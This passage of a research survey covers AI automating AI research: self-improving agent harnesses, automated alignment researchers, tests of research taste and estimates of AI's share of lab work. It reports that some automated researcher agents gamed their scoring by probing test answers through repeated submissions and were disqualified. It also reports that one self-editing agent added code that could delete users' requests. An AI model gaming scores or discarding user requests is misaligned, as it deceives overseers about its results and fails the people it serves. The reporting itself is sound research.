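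The search had selected agents for their scores on 50 Polyglot tasks, so those scores overstated the improvement. On the whole benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model that suggested improvements also saw SWE-bench's private tests, so agents could have built answers into their code. The researchers looked for this and found no sign of it. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen, so its improvements were not just memorised answers.

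OpenHands, a human-designed harness, scored 51.0% on the same SWE-bench tasks with the same model. It was the best open harness whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, and the search had roughly matched it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, because a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants.

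### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that suggested improvements, which people had designed for programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable by putting the code that solves tasks and the code that improves it into one program, so an agent can rewrite both.

Researchers tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and on designing rewards that teach a simulated robot to move. The hyperagents' score rose from 0 to 0.710 on new papers and from 0.060 to 0.372 on a new robot task. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero on both in its median run. After people adapted it to each task, it scored 0.590 and 0.348. The hyperagents, which adapted automatically, scored higher than that version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

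The agent started with a score of zero because the underlying model's answers were in the wrong format, so the score did not show that the model was incapable of judging papers. The agent gained some of its points just by learning how to submit an answer.

To test whether the agents had become better at improving agents, the researchers froze the agents' improvement procedures and gave them 50 rounds on a new task, building a grader for olympiad mathematics.

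| What the new run took from earlier runs | Median gain in score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 |
| The code that solves tasks | 0.100 |
| The improvement procedure | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The agents had given themselves a record of scores across rounds and a memory for theories about what had worked, both of which are useful in any field. But the advantage nearly disappeared in longer runs where the improvement procedure could keep changing. After 200 rounds, agents that started with the earlier improvements scored 0.640 and those that started from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that chance could explain. The earlier runs had provided a head start, but there was no clear evidence that they raised the final level. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet established self-accelerating improvement. The models, tasks and tests all stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in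 the main experiments.

### Fixing one weakness at a time

*Self-Harness* takes a more cautious approach. A model attempts a set of practice tasks, and the system groups its failures by cause and by the behaviour that led to them. For example, two agents that both run out of time may need different repairs, because one repeats a failing command and the other never stops exploring. The same model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure.

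Let $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ be the change in the number of practice tasks solved and $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ the change on a separate set whose records the model never sees. The system accepts an edit only if

$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_{\text{out}} \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}},\Delta_{\text{out}}) > 0.$$

Hangfan Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models on three benchmarks, and both sets of scores rose in all nine combinations. GLM-5 had both the smallest overall gain, 3.5 percentage points on SWE-bench, and the largest, 40.6 points on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks across several applications.

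The separate tasks were not a fully independent test, because the system used them to decide which edits to keep. Suppose an edit has no real effect, and chance raises each score 40% of the time, lowers it 40% of the time and leaves it unchanged 20% of the time. The edit would pass with probability $0.6^2 - 0.2^2 = 0.32$. Chance can't plausibly explain a 40-point gain, but it could explain part of the smaller gains. The starting harnesses were also deliberately minimal, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could improve a harness that engineers had already refined.

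*Meta-Harness* started from strong human designs on TerminalBench-2. A separate agent, Claude Code running on Opus 4.6, writes new harnesses for the model under test. It can search the code, scores and full records of every earlier attempt. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files before each round of proposals.

In a text classification experiment, the best harness reached 56.7% accuracy when the agent could read the full records, but only 41.3% when it saw just code and scores. Adding summaries of the records to the code and scores did not help, and the best harness then reached 38.7%. Unlike a score, the full record may show why a harness failed, for instance because it discarded the relevant example ten steps earlier.

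The harness that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6% on new examples from the same three datasets, compared with 40.9% for the best human design. It also gave the model less than a quarter as much text. On nine datasets not used in the search, its lead was smaller, 73.1% to 70.2%.

On TerminalBench-2 it scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, behind one human-built harness that scored 81.8%. With Haiku 4.5 it came first, 2.1 points ahead of the best human-built harness. That lead is only weak evidence that the automatic design was better, because it amounts to about two of the 89 tasks, and the search used the same tasks as the final test.

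### Changing the harness and the parameters together

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent change both code and parameters. After each attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 either edits the harness around OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b or uses reinforcement learning to train a small set of additional parameters for it. In all three experiments, Claude began with the harness and switched to training when progress stalled.

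| Task | Start | Harness only | Harness and parameters | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Speed of a GPU routine (1,500 divided by microseconds) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Correcting noisy gene data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Training added something on every task, but this does not show that the two kinds of change help each other. For that, their combined gain should exceed the sum of their separate gains. If $S_0$ is the starting score, $S_H$ the score with harness edits, $S_W$ the score with training alone and $S_{HW}$ the score with both, the extra benefit is

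$$I = S_{HW} - S_H - S_W + S_0.$$

Hebbar and colleagues did not measure $S_W$, the score from training alone. On the legal task, $I = 70.1 - 50.0 + 13.5 - S_W = 33.6 - S_W$, so the combination gained more than the sum of the separate gains only if training alone would have scored below 33.6%. On the GPU task, the harness edits achieved almost nothing, and training alone might have done as well as the combination.

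The paper describes running the model's scripts on the legal test cases during training, so the score of 70.1% may not carry over to new cases. On the gene data, the improvement after training came from two lines of code that rounded the corrected counts to whole numbers and removed negative ones. A harness edit could have added those lines, though none did.

Two searches can also exploit the same weakness in a test. Hebbar and colleagues warn that the harness and the model may adapt to each other, producing a high score that drops sharply when either one changes.

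### Which models gain from a better harness

A harness search can succeed because one model writes good updates or because another uses them well. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities separately, with seven models writing updates and six acting as the agents that used them. The updates were mostly "skills", written procedures that an agent can load when it needs them.

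Which model wrote the updates made little difference. On every benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. On SkillsBench, which tests the use of such procedures, updates from the small Qwen3.5-9B raised scores by 3.8 points, while updates from Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 2.3.

The model using the updates mattered much more. The table gives each model's largest gain on SWE-bench, and its behaviour with skills on SkillsBench.

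| Model | SWE-bench score before | Gain in points | Attempts in which it loads a skill | Of those, attempts in which it follows the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 96% | 76% |

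The weakest model often failed to load the instructions or stopped following them as the task went on. Lin and colleagues think the strongest models gained little because they already solved most of the tasks. That explanation fits the SWE-bench results, but Opus initially failed about three-quarters of the SkillsBench tasks and still gained only 5.8 points. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) also found that a skill that helped frontier models could have no effect on weak ones or make them worse, and recommends testing a harness on models of different strengths.

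Writing updates is harder when an agent can change more of the harness and nothing checks its edits. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), each model read 60 records from five fields and rewrote its own harness, with no test to reject bad versions. The stronger model in each family gained more. GPT-5.6 Luna ended 9.23 points below its starting score because it had added code that shortened the conversation history and could delete the user's requests. The model then inspected its surroundings repeatedly until time ran out. *Self-Harness* would probably have rejected that edit because it requires every change to pass a test.

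Even tested edits run into limits. An August 2026 study of nine models found gains of up to 16.6 points, but they levelled off early. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) remeasured three searches on a planning benchmark. Scores had risen by 0.053 to 0.065, entirely because the agents delivered a plan more often, and the plans themselves were no better. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that harness searches can overfit badly and may not beat simpler ways of using more computation on each task, such as making several attempts.

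### Whether the next model absorbs the gains

In July 2026 the AI researcher Lilian Weng argued that self-improvement will begin in the harness. The experiments above support this in one respect, since agents can already propose, test and keep changes to a harness without anyone training a new model. A common objection is that the next model will do unaided what its predecessor needed a better harness to do.

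The Darwin Gödel Machine provides evidence both for and against the view that better models make harness edits unnecessary. On Polyglot, its search raised o3-mini's score from 14.2% to 30.7% over 80 rounds of harness edits. Switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the original harness raised the score more, to 35.6%, and the improved harness added only 1.2 points to Claude's score. On SWE-bench, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the original harness and 59.5% in the one that the search had developed for its predecessor, a larger gain than the older model had made.

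*TTHE* (2026) reports another gain that carried over. A harness that DeepSeek's model had developed for a batch of database questions raised GPT-5.5's score on the same batch from 36% to 68%. The result shows that a different, capable model could use the harness, but it doesn't show whether the harness would help with new questions.

Whether better models absorb an edit therefore depends on what the edit does. A reminder to create the required file becomes unnecessary once models do this reliably, but a model that plans well may still perform poorly without a suitable editing tool. Lin and colleagues found that the strongest models gained little from written procedures on SWE-bench, which suggests that many of these procedures, like the reminder, become unnecessary as models improve.

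Developers can also deliberately transfer the gains from a better harness to a model. In *Coupled Harness–Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 first attempted a series of problems while the system added missing tools and corrected the rules for choosing among them. The system kept an edit only if it could still solve every problem it had solved before. The researchers then froze the harness and fine-tuned an open Qwen model on successful examples of tool use. If AI companies train new models on work that better harnesses made possible, harness edits will contribute to those models even where the edits are no longer needed.

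## Choosing problems and judging results

Every search described so far began with a task and a score, and people nearly always chose both. Choosing them well takes research taste, the skill of deciding which problems, experiments and results deserve effort.

Some agents have now carried out whole research projects, from the first hypothesis to the written report, but people still supplied something to each one.

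### Papers by The AI Scientist

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a program that Sakana AI and its academic partners released in 2024. A user names a field of machine learning, and the program proposes ideas, drops any that closely resemble published work, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. The 2024 version started from a code template that already reproduced a standard training run. A later version writes its own starting code, tries many variants of an experiment and builds on the best one.

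In 2025 the researchers submitted three papers written by the later version of the program to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They gave the program the workshop's theme, picked the most promising outputs at each stage and chose the final three papers, but did not edit them. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which. Two of the papers scored below the average acceptance threshold and one scored above it. The researchers withdrew that paper, as they had planned, but the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise.

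The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, three ordinary papers have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance:

$$1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973.$$

Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. They also point out that their filtering only saved money, because the program would have written the same three papers without it. But someone would have had to pick those three out from all the others, which is itself a form of research taste.

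The program's automated reviewer is not yet good enough to do this. On papers published after its training data ends, it had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on good papers and on bad ones) of 66%, the same as human reviewers in a 2021 experiment at another conference. But the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the bad papers and rejected 17% of the good ones, while the human reviewers accepted 17% of the bad papers and rejected 52% of the good ones. If 32 papers out of 100 deserve acceptance, the automated reviewer would accept about 27 of them plus 35 others, while the human reviewers would accept about 15 plus 12 others. Accepting so many bad papers matters more when a program can keep producing papers.

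### Weak models supervising strong ones

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One of its open problems is how people could supervise a model more capable than themselves, and researchers study this by having a weak model train a strong one. The usual score is the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{weak}}}.$$

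Here $s$ is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak one, $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's own accuracy, and $s_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct answers. If these are 75%, 60% and 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 total hours of work that cost about $18,000.

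In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), people chose the problem, the two small models, the data and the scoring method. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow than when they planned their own work.

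The comparison with people is uneven. The researchers tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. Two people working eight hours a day would have worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit an unlimited number of answers for scoring, which let them tune their methods to the test data.

Some agents used this to cheat. An agent could change its prediction for one test question, leave the others alone, and see from the score whether the new answer was right. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and they disqualified the entries that used them. Anthropic had picked the problem because it has a single objective score, but people still had to inspect how the agents achieved that score.

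The agents' best method also worked on new data, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made programming worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which could easily be noise. They tested only one idea and one simple way of getting the model's preferences, so this is weak evidence about whether the agents' other methods would work at that scale.

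### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied a similar system to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and leaking private information. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research and then proposed ways to train the bad behaviour out of a small model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one GPU.

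The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that training had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. An agent therefore couldn't do well by improving only on the easiest benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged general abilities.

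The best methods beat the untrained models on a hidden benchmark for all ten problems. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was picked from about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as support for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find.

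They also tested whether starting from a human idea helps. Thirty runs that began with one did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although different starting directions had helped the weak-to-strong agents. This is possibly because all the later agents had read the survey, which already suggested where to start.

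| Project | What people supplied | What the agents chose | How people checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist's workshop papers | The theme, and a selection at each stage | Ideas, code, experiments and text | Blind peer review |
| Weak models supervising strong ones | The problem, models, data, score and starting directions | Hypotheses, methods and experiments | New datasets, one production trial and a search for cheating |
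| Ten alignment failures | The failures, benchmarks, compute limits and rules about data | Training methods and data | A hidden benchmark, larger models and simulated conversations |

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet had used the same kind of audit to choose its data, and the audit covers only these failures, so the result is little evidence about alignment in general. An agent also can't work this way on a failure that nobody has noticed, because no benchmark for it exists.

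### Can an agent build a good test?

People chose the benchmarks for these projects, so Li and colleagues asked an agent to build some. In AutoBenchmark, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 writes ten research tasks, watches other agents attempt them, and revises the tasks over ten rounds. A useful benchmark has to be hard for current models, so lower scores from these agents are better. A language model checks each version for impossible tasks and other faults, such as leaked answers.

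The researchers varied how much direction people gave. In one run, the agent chose everything itself. In others, a person wrote either one sentence about the aim or a detailed specification with a selection of sources. The task in Rebuttal Bench is to judge whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism, and the task in Graveyard Bench is to avoid ideas that earlier research has ruled out. The table shows scores from two models whose results the agent never saw.

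| Benchmark | Human direction | Nemotron 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own choice | None | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed, with sources | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed, with sources | 52 | 84.4 |

Claude's largest gap, 98.0 against 65.9, is hard to interpret because the two benchmarks cover different subjects and the unaided score comes from a single run. The two versions of Rebuttal Bench are easier to compare, but the detailed version had both better instructions and better sources, so either could explain its lower score. With only ten tasks, failing one completely can change a score by ten points, which is more than the difference between Claude's two Graveyard scores.

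A third benchmark, about bugs that quietly make training worse, gives cleaner evidence. After five rounds the agent had stopped making progress, and the researchers split the run into two branches. In one, a person gave the agent three instructions, including to use complete source files instead of excerpts. The best benchmark from that branch was harder. Nemotron scored 48.8 on it, compared with 83.8 on the best one from the branch without instructions. The branches shared the same history, so the advice is the most likely explanation for the difference, though this comparison was also made only once.

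Muse Spark also marked the answers and checked the benchmarks for faults, so it may have missed its own mistakes. Claude only attempted the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how well a stronger model would build a benchmark. Li and colleagues expect the need for human direction to change as models improve.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested a smaller kind of decision, what to do next in a research session. It used records of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems between January and March 2026, and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Claude models were given the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the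 time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

These figures don't mean that the model makes better choices than researchers, because Anthropic had selected moments at which the researcher went wrong. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a share $p$ of all decisions were detours, the model would win half of them overall when

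$$0.64p + 0.20(1-p) = 0.5,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.68$. Researchers would have to go astray in about two-thirds of their decisions for the model to match them.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since the models were tested on the same moments. But each percentage has a standard error of about four points, and a Claude judge may favour Claude's suggestions. Nobody carried out the suggestions either, so the judge had to compare the researcher's actual results with a guess at what the model's suggestions would have produced.

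### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two research proposals on AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher confidently scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

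Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't rank the models, and even a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. But the leading models did surprisingly poorly, given how good they are at programming and mathematics.

Researchers' preferences are also an uncertain standard. Before discussion, their estimated agreement was only 53%, close to chance. A commenter on a forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also doesn't show which proposals would have worked, because nobody carried them out. In earlier studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than human ones, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas.

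In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six leading models each read seven recent papers, proposed five small experiments per paper, and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, and three models judged their value. An agent's first choice was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the first experiment an agent wrote down was the favourite about as often, so the agents' ranking added little. The judges called 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. No person assessed any of them, and two of the three judges were also among the models under test. This is a weakness because language models tend to judge research generously. Kanke cites *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test on 1,099 research proposals, as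 evidence that models are strongly biased towards approving such proposals.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) judged agents' research proposals against later research rather than by anyone's opinion. They let agents read the literature up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals resembled the 2026 papers only 18% as closely as those papers resembled one another. The agents often identified the same problems as the human papers, but rarely proposed the same concrete approach.

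The researchers had experts compare proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and the proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst ratings. This counts against the explanation that the agents matched poorly because their ideas were original. But the 18% is a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do, because the human authors could also respond to events and papers from 2026, and several of the tested models are small or old, such as Llama 4 Scout.

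### Where models beat the experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports the most favourable result for AI, on tasks with a fixed problem and a clear score. The model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate agent writes the code, so programming skill matters less. Each of the eight tasks, such as choosing training data, allows 40 hours on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

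A model that needs 10 GPU-hours to match what the expert achieved in 20 has a "compute multiplier" of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, so the recent acceleration is mainly in how quickly models reach a good result.

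Jaffe and Sherburn then hid the score on four of the tasks, so the model had to work out for itself what success meant. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts could also see the score when they worked, so 0.54 probably understates how the model compares with people under equal conditions.

None of the 540 submissions that the researchers classified used a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any expert's submission. This shows that the tasks rewarded skilful use of known methods, not that models and people differ. The tasks also didn't test the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn list as a limitation.

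### One more skill, or a lack of feedback?

One view is that research taste is a skill models can learn like any other. Anthropic considers this possible and compares taste with explaining jokes, which language models once failed at and then learned to do. Models have improved on both the next-step test and TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn add that AI companies may not yet be training models for this skill directly, in which case progress could speed up when they do.

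Agents may also need less taste than people do. Wen and colleagues suggest that trying many different ideas might be enough, and report that their agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Suppose that one idea in 100 works. An agent that tries 150 ideas has a good chance of finding at least one that does:

$$1 - 0.99^{150} \approx 0.78.$$

A researcher with better taste, whose ideas work one time in ten, would need only about 14 tries for the same chance. If each try takes half an hour on one GPU, the agent's lack of taste adds 68 GPU-hours, which is a small amount of compute. If each try were as large as SmolLM3's main training run, it would add about 38 million GPU-hours.

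Trying many ideas also requires a reliable way to recognise the ones that work. If only one or two of 150 ideas work and the test wrongly passes 5% of the others, it will produce about seven false successes. Anthropic accepts that evaluation could become the main bottleneck in alignment research if agents can generate ideas this cheaply.

The opposing view is that the missing ingredient is feedback. Automation of the other parts of AI research advanced when a program could score a change quickly, for example by measuring running time or loss. It may take many people years of work to find out whether a problem was worth choosing, and even then no one knows what the alternatives would have produced. *TASTE* and the hidden-score trials fit this view, because the models did worst where they had no clear measure of success.

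Without such a measure, mistakes can also go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many alignment research tasks are hard to supervise, so automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents spot. Developers could then be confident that an unsafe model was safe, even if the agents had honestly done their best.

People on both sides accept much of the same evidence. Designing experiments for a fixed problem gives quick feedback, and models have improved rapidly at it. The two sides disagree about whether that skill will carry over to choosing problems. So far the tests of problem choice are small, and most rely on expert opinion or AI judges, so they can't settle the question.

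Better training data might help. Published papers mostly leave out failed attempts, but research agents record theirs automatically, and Wen and colleagues propose training future agents on those records. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict whether an experiment will work before anyone runs it. Both proposals would train models to judge which projects are likely to reach their goals, but not which goals are worth pursuing. Li and colleagues say researchers do not yet know how to delegate that second judgement.

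## How much of the labs' work AI now does

Most of the experiments so far tested AI on tasks that researchers had built for testing. Outsiders have a harder time finding out what AI does inside the companies, because they depend on what those companies publish or agree to show them. Some of the published figures measure AI's share of the work, while others measure each employee's output or how fast models improve. AI could write nearly all of a company's code without making its models improve much faster, for instance if progress depended mainly on computing power.

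### Code, output and success at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of quality.

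If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that code, the remaining 20% was $0.2 \times 8 = 1.6$ times as much code per engineer as in 2024. If Claude wrote 90%, the remainder was 0.8 times as much. Either way, nearly all of Claude's code added to what engineers used to produce rather than replacing it.

Additional code isn't necessarily worth much. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code but did not release proportionally more new software. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but nobody would otherwise have done it, so Claude did not save the company that time.

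Anthropic also measures how often Claude succeeds. On the most open-ended coding tasks, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would have expected this to take two to three days. But another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded, and it may miss the same faults as the copy that did the work. Engineers may also give Claude different tasks as they learn what it can do, which could affect the success rate.

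In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited Anthropic's figures, and that the company published them days after filing to go public.

Other companies have released different kinds of evidence, which makes them hard to compare. OpenAI has classified its researchers' use of coding agents by phase of research, while Google has reported the effects of individual systems, such as the 1% cut in Gemini's training time.

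### From lines of code to research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. Kwa (2026) starts from a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output $Y$ depends on the amount of code $q_n$ and the amount of everything else $q_o$:

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}.$$

If the amount of code increases by a factor of $M$ and the rest stays the same, output increases by a factor of $M^\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If they spent half their time on coding and $M = 8$, output increases by a factor of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$.

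The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and running experiments. Kwa found that the estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how much it can. If extra code were nearly useless without the other work, researchers would spend less time coding. To still produce eight times as much code, they would have to code over 20 times as fast, which would free a lot of time for the other work.

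The formula's result is much more sensitive to how much each line of code contributes. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long, the middle of that range, the increase after adjusting for length is 4.4-fold and the formula gives 2.1. Researchers may also be producing code of little value. Kwa mentions colleagues who had AI build a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, which they would never have written by hand.

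Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree. Even if so, the models would not improve 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites an estimate that the speed of research grows as labour productivity to the power of 0.55, so a 2.83-fold gain in researchers' productivity would make research as a whole $2.83^{0.55} \approx 1.8$ times as fast.

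### Why self-reports mislead

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects and could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). AI tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust later self-reports.

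In a larger experiment that METR began in August 2025, AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten returning developers and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some of their tasks.

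For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. If AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and eight hours on each of the other two, the true saving is 24 hours out of 100, or 24%. But if the developer keeps the last two tasks out of the experiment to avoid doing them by hand, the measured saving is 8 hours out of 80, or 10%.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. The gap may arise because people use AI for less important tasks that have become quick, such as making an interactive display of their data.

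Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. Their estimates may be more accurate, or the staff may have overcorrected.

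Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and cited as evidence a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence, because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

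The March poll was much larger, with 130 people, and it asked about projects that staff would have been working on regardless, which should exclude the less important extras. But Anthropic concedes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about such subtleties. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the median answer, if taken literally, would mean AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood considered this very unlikely.

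METR's newest experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids both problems by giving everyone the same task and an AI model. Nobody has to work without AI, so developers have less reason to stay away. Participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. But this was a pilot on a single task with a clear score, and it measured the gain from one model to the next, not the total gain from AI.

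### Anthropic's own estimate of its speed

A company can also estimate how fast its models are improving, which is closer to what matters than lines of code. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. In August, it published a risk report covering February to July. In that report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production codebases and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

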